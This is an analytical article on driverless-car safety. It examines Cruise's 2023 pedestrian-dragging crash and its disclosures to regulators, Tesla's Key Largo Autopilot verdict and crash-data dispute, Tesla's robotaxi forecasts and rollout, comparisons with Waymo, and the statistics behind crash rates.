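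Cruise and the California DMV have never agreed about how much video Cruise showed at their meeting on 3 October. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV "the complete video multiple times" at the meeting.

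Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted playback in three of the day's briefings. A forensic review could not establish which video the DMV was shown. Cruise had planned to show the video without explaining it, so nobody in the room pointed out the second movement. Afterwards one employee wrote to another that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

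That conclusion deserves some caution because the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Still, in Cruise's favor, the company sent NHTSA the full recording within hours. It also showed it to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials that afternoon, with no technical trouble and a full discussion of the dragging.

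Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, although the agency's rules require a description of what happens after a crash. This omission is worse for the company than the problem with the video, because a bad connection might explain why officials missed part of a video but not why a written report left out the dragging.

### The suspension and the end of Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise's cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers on board (Dnistran, 2023, *California Suspends GM’s Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks*). The Public Utilities Commission then suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, according to KQED. Three days after the DMV's order, Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise was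 halting all driverless operations, including in states that had not ordered it to stop.

In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that would keep them stationary after a similar collision, Fortune reported. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to the Axios article *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

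The financial penalties were small. The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, its maximum, for providing incomplete information, according to Claims Journal's *cruise News*. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over its crash reports. Cruise also admitted to a federal charge of falsifying a report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Together, these penalties came to about $2.1 million, less than 1 percent of the $263 million that Mission Local said Cruise was losing every month in the second half of 2023. Losing the permit was a far heavier punishment, because Cruise had to keep paying for a robotaxi business it could no longer run.

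GM withdrew in December 2024 partly because of the crash, but Cruise had already been losing money, and GM also cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. NHTSA closed its investigation soon afterwards. Transport Topics' *Cruise News Updates* lists a cut of almost half of Cruise's workforce in February 2025 and another 101 layoffs that July. No Cruise robotaxi service was operating by late 2026.

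### Key Largo: the driver, the car and the missing data

Blame for a crash is harder to divide when someone is in the driver's seat. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

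The Post featured the crash in a December 2023 article about drivers using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla, which by then seldom answered reporters, published a rebuttal. It accused the Post of leaving out that McGee was pressing the accelerator to hold about 60 mph, overriding the 45 mph Autopilot had set for the road, and that the car had warned him it would not brake. Tesla also pointed out that McGee had accepted responsibility and settled with the families before they sued Tesla.

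These points are substantial, and an account of the crash that covered only Autopilot's failure to stop would be misleading. But they don't answer the Post's main complaint, that Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from working on that kind of road at all. A driver can be badly at fault even if the car should not have let him do what he did, and a Miami jury took roughly that view in August 2025, when it found Tesla 33 percent responsible.

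Later that month, Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* described how the plaintiffs obtained a "collision snapshot", the file recording what the car's cameras had detected. Electrek had already covered the dispute over the data, but the hacker's role in recovering it was new.

The car had uploaded the snapshot to Tesla right after the crash, and Tesla's servers had sent a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. About two months later a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the computer holding the snapshot. Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

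For years Tesla said it did not have the file. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly. That October he searched a forensic copy and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with proof that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with a Tesla Autopilot engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy, unless another copy survived elsewhere.

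Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the reporters that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. The plaintiffs' lawyers called it deliberate. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence of intent, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of getting the data themselves. (Greentheonly has an interest in the story too, as the plaintiffs' consultant, although the court records support the main parts of his account.)

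Both sides said the snapshot helped them. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian at 116 feet, while still planning a path through them. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the hazards and gave no warning. Smith argued that McGee had plenty of time to react. At 62 mph a car travels 91 feet a second, so it covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, and even hard braking on a dry road takes about 130 feet. A driver who first noticed the SUV at 170 feet would probably have hit it. Smith's argument therefore works only if an attentive driver would have noticed the end of the road before getting that close to the SUV. That is plausible, because signs and reflectors marked the end of the road.

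The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the data dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, the size of the $243 million award partly reflects what jurors thought of Tesla's behaviour after the crash, so it isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous Autopilot is.

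Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million, based on the figures above. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief against the verdict that day, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

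### Staff cuts at NHTSA and the Zoox findings

NHTSA needs staff who can interpret this kind of data. In February 2025 the Post reported that government staff cuts had removed three of the roughly seven people there who worked on autonomous vehicles. It is safest to credit this story to the paper, since Siddiqui's move to the DOGE beat at about that time doesn't show that he wrote it.

Musk was overseeing DOGE while NHTSA was investigating his company's software, which was an obvious conflict of interest. The figures alone don't show that anyone singled out the team to help Tesla. The government was dismissing large numbers of probationary employees at the time, most of them recent hires, and a new specialist team tends to have many recent hires. The effect on a manufacturer under investigation may be much the same whatever the motive. The cuts did not stop NHTSA from pursuing Tesla, since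 it opened another investigation of FSD in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights. It is unclear whether the cuts slowed the agency down or whether the team has since regained its old size.

The Post also reported on federal oversight of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, using California public records to obtain findings that NHTSA had not published. This reporting, too, is best credited to the Post. It is mildly reassuring about the paper's independence, since the Post's owner founded Amazon.

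Zoox had self-certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met the federal equipment standards. NHTSA began examining that claim in 2023. The agency ended the inquiry in August 2025 by granting Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. In return, Zoox agreed to remove or cover any statement that those cars complied with the standards. Zoox would need separate federal approval to charge fares.

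A car can fail an equipment standard without being dangerous. One with no human driver, for example, may be just as safe without a mirror. But the public could not judge whether Zoox's departures from the standards were harmless until the federal agency's findings came out through a state records law.

### One injury in five million miles

One well-documented crash, in which a Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over, was enough to show that the pullover response was unsafe and to justify recalling all 950 of the company's cars, since they all needed the new software. Single cases can also establish facts about a company's conduct. Cruise filed incomplete reports in one case and Tesla failed to produce the snapshot in another, whatever the companies did in other cases.

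Quinn Emanuel repeats Cruise's statement that this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen at random and at a steady rate, one in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an alarming one per 900,000 miles to an excellent one per 200 million, which is about the 95 percent range for a single event.

Having more cases isn't always enough to calculate a rate. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise, it had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Those four reports had no mileage attached, so they can't be turned into one.

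Cruise had records of every mile its cars had driven, and it could replay the crash in simulation. When it filed the recall, it estimated that without the new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

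## Tesla's robotaxi promises and the service on the road

Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, six months after General Motors gave up on Cruise. Musk had told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, so the service started about five years later than he originally forecast. He has made many forecasts with specific dates since 2019.

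| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020. About a dozen in June 2025 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in Texas and California in 2025 | Not delivered. Tesla now aims for the second quarter of 2027 |
| October 2024 | Cybercab in production no later than 2027 | Production began in the second quarter of 2026 |
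| June 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of robotaxis, perhaps a million, in 2026 | About 1,300 by December 2026 |
| July 2025 | Service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin, with safety monitors, and the Bay Area, with human drivers |
| October 2025 | 8 to 10 metro areas by the end of 2025, with no monitors in much of Austin | A few cars without monitors in January 2026. Six more metro areas by July, counting the Bay Area |

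*Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin* (Condon, 2025) covers the forecasts up to the launch, though it dates the million-robotaxi remark to January 2024. The October 2025 forecast comes from VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, a digest of Tesla's earnings call.

Tesla also fell far short of the July 2025 forecast. The Japan Times reported that Waymo was then operating in areas with about 3 percent of the US population, more than eight years after it began testing a service in Phoenix. Austin and the Bay Area together have roughly 10 million people, also about 3 percent, and Tesla's service did not reach all of them. But Tesla did start building the Cybercab on time.

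Musk's record elsewhere is similar. The journalists Kirsten Grind, Jack Ewing and two colleagues checked 602 goals he had set for his companies over 15 years. He met about 19 percent as promised and was late or failed on about 35 percent, according to a passage quoted by dshr. The others were too vague to judge, had no public update or were not yet due. Of the goals that could be checked, he met about a third as promised.

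### "We, Robot"

Musk unveiled the Cybercab on 10 October 2024 at the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Facing skepticism, Elon Musk unveils prototype for driverless robotaxi* describes invited guests taking short rides on the studio's closed roads in cars without steering wheels or pedals. Musk said the car would cost about $30,000. He also promised that Model 3 and Model Y owners' cars in Texas and California would drive unsupervised in 2025.

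Tesla's shares fell more than 7 percent the next morning. McKenna (2024), in *Elon Musk’s robotaxi event proves a flop, driving Tesla shares down 7%*, reported that many analysts had wanted data on the software's progress and got none. Wells Fargo analysts who attended compared the demonstration to a "slow & short amusement park ride" and pointed out that Waymo was already giving 100,000 rides a week. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, a longtime supporter of Tesla, denied that the event was a disappointment but also wanted more detail. The fall is weak evidence about the technology because the shares had risen nearly 40 percent in six months and some analysts had predicted that investors would sell after the event.

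Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specializes in new transportation technology, told the Los Angeles Times that a prototype is no evidence of whether a company can operate it safely without a driver. That is a little too strong, because the event showed that Tesla could build 20 or so vehicles and get its Cybercabs around a short route. But Tesla chose the route, could rehearse it and kept ordinary traffic away.

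Even a flawless evening would have proved little about safety. By a rule of thumb, *n* miles without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below three failures per *n* miles. If the cars had driven 500 miles in all without a mistake, one could therefore be 95 percent confident only that they failed less often than once every 167 miles. Human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes.

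### Austin, June 2025

After demonstrating its robotaxis at a film studio, Tesla launched a service on public streets on 22 June 2025, with 10 to 20 Model Ys in a mapped part of south Austin and a flat fare of $4.20. An employee in the front passenger seat could stop the car with a kill switch, and Tesla sometimes used chase cars and remote drivers as backup, according to The American Bazaar. The service avoided bad weather, highways, airports and complicated intersections.

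Tesla invited the riders, many of whom were investors or online personalities who already admired the company. One described the app as "basically Uber". The American Bazaar quotes the remark from The Washington Post without naming the reporter. Siddiqui was covering DOGE by then, so he may not have contributed to the Post's report.

The riders liked the service, but they filmed almost everything, including the cars' mistakes. Rob Maurer, a former Tesla podcaster, was in a car that began a left turn, abandoned it and swerved back, briefly driving in a lane for oncoming traffic. No car was coming the other way, but a driver behind honked. Another tester's car needed help from a remote operator. Some riders had to walk to find their cars, one of them about a quarter of a mile.

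A photograph posted by Ashok Elluswamy, who led the program, showed a screen with a first-day total of 112 rides and 499 miles (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times*). Those miles were far better evidence than the Burbank rides because the cars had to deal with other drivers. But 499 miles was too few to estimate a crash rate, and a monitor was on board throughout.

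### From a dozen cars to a thousand

Tesla began offering rides without safety monitors in Austin on 22 January 2026, using only "a few" of its cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). It added Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). The service grew slowly at first. Nearly a year after Musk's forecast about half the population, the Bloomberg reporter Kara Carlson counted 59 vehicles in the whole fleet, all in those three cities.

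Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists seven metro areas where the service was live, but the service in the San Francisco Bay Area still used supervised FSD with a human driver. California regulates that service as a chauffeur business, and it isn't a robotaxi service under the definition used here.

Paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July, but only 380,000 of those were without a monitor or driver, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla announced that its driverless total had passed one million miles on 3 September, the day it put Cybercabs into service in Austin (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By the end of September the total was nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles), according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's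 quarterly results.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* noted that Tesla did not explain whether this included supervised driving. If every mile was driverless, the fleet must have averaged about 127,000 miles a day since the end of September, or nearly 100 miles for each of 1,300 cars. That is feasible, so the total could be entirely driverless or could include supervised miles. Cybercabs were by then running in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add them in Miami on 10 December.

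Estimates of the fleet's size vary by source. NHTSA estimated 1,000 Tesla robotaxis in October 2026, including Model Ys and Cybercabs. The figure of more than 1,300 in December comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with sightings by volunteers. Texas's register counts cars that Tesla has listed as driverless, whether or not they are carrying passengers. In late November it held 1,107 Cybercabs, of which riders had logged only 518, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026).

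Counts based on sightings can be much too low. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) relied on volunteers who had spotted only eight Tesla robotaxis carrying riders in Austin in a week of September. The enthusiasts who had come for the Cybercab launch had just left, so there were fewer people to log the cars. Tesla's totals imply about a million driverless miles that month, which would take about 185 cars across all its cities at 200 miles a day, a typical distance for a taxi. By late October, there had been a week in which Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo.

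Regulators are still examining the Cybercab. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that a car without a steering wheel or pedals meets federal standards, with answers due by 30 October. Tesla said that month that it was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. In *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Dow (2026) asked what a private owner would do with one before Tesla released unsupervised FSD to customers.

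### Waymo on the same measures

Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, over 100 times Tesla's driverless total six months later. The gap in weekly miles is much smaller. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally. Musk had declared victory based on the one week in Austin.

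Waymo also operates in more cities than Tesla and has completed more paid driverless rides. When Tesla launched with about a dozen cars, Waymo had more than 1,500 in four cities and had just completed its 10 millionth paid ride. Tesla's second-quarter filing charts paid miles but doesn't give the number of rides, so the two services are hard to compare directly.

Waymo has also published much more about safety. A 2025 study by its researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable streets. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had a stake in both studies, but they compared similar outcomes in similar places. Insurance claims are a particularly useful check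 because people injured by a car have a reason to file a claim whether or not a human was driving.

Crash and injury rates can miss a repeated mistake if the cars don't hit anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Austin's school district reported at least 19 similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo had already issued recalls after its cars hit a utility pole, gates and chains.

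In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition about Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate.

Tesla has argued that its human supervision makes its service more reliable than Waymo's. As evidence, it told California regulators that Waymo cars stalled in the streets during a December 2025 blackout in San Francisco. The criticism of Waymo is fair, but it supports keeping the drivers that Tesla is trying to remove.

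### One crash per 57,000 miles

By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis. Tesla had not published the mileage for the same period, so Lambert, whose analysis dshr quotes, projected a total of 800,000 miles from the about 700,000 paid miles driven through November. That works out to one crash per 57,000 miles, which he estimated was nearly four times the rate for ordinary drivers.

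With only fourteen crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is about twice the human rate that Lambert's comparison implies, roughly one per 220,000 miles. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but an error in the mileage or a difference in what counts as a crash could.

Paid miles don't include the driving between rides. Awad Abdelhalim of MIT found that about 44 percent of Waymo's miles were driven without a passenger. If Tesla's cars drove empty as often, 800,000 paid miles would mean about 1.4 million miles in total, or one crash per 102,000 miles. But the paid total may include Bay Area rides with human drivers, which would make Austin's mileage smaller. Tesla said in October 2025 that its Austin cars had covered more than 250,000 miles in their first four months. At that pace, they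 would have reached about 425,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash per 30,000 miles.

The monitors complicate matters further, since they could prevent crashes that the software would have caused. (A monitor who stops the car suddenly could also get it hit from behind.)

Crash counts also depend on what gets reported, and companies running driverless cars have to report minor incidents that human drivers often never mention to the police or an insurer. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider reportedly sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a crash with a fixed object and a hospitalization, following Tesla's report to NHTSA. If a human driver had hit the same pothole, the incident would probably not appear in any crash statistics.

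Later data allows a better estimate. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a Substack article critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The rates and ranges below come from those counts and the mileage given above.

| Tesla robotaxis | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | Range allowed by chance |
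|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 (estimate) | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Driverless, to July 2026 | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 | 22,000 to 92,000 |
| Driverless, August and September 2026 | 15 | 1.6 million | 107,000 | 65,000 to 190,000 |
| All driverless, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles, citing a rise from three driverless crashes a month to nine in August. Tesla's mileage figures suggest that miles rose faster than crashes, and that the distance between crashes more than doubled. However, the ranges still overlap, and the improvement depends on mileage that Tesla reported itself.

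Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that the two crashes that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board.

Motorhead found that in five of the 43 crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped or could not proceed on its own. It found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. These crashes are weak evidence of how well the software drives, but they belong in the service's safety record because the service relies on remote drivers when the software gets stuck.

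### Autopilot's 2.87 million miles

Mismatched comparisons have also made Tesla look better than it should. In early 2019 the company reported one crash for every 2.87 million miles on Autopilot, against one per 436,000 miles for ordinary American cars, which made Autopilot look 6.6 times as safe.

But Tesla's report also gave a crash rate for its cars when driven without Autopilot but with other active safety features on. They went 1.76 million miles per crash, about four times the national average, so most of the advantage had nothing to do with Autopilot. Teslas were newer than the average car, their owners were not typical drivers, and Tesla may have counted crashes differently from the government.

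The kind of road could account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. To illustrate Siddiqui's objection to the statistic, suppose drivers crash once every 3 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, whether or not they use Autopilot. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on highways but only 30 percent of other miles are, there will be one crash per 2.5 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.25 million without it. Autopilot would look twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes.

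Tesla now advertises that FSD has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. A report quoted by dshr describes an investigation alleging that Tesla counted only FSD crashes that set off airbags or similar restraints, then compared them with a national average that includes thousands of fender-benders.
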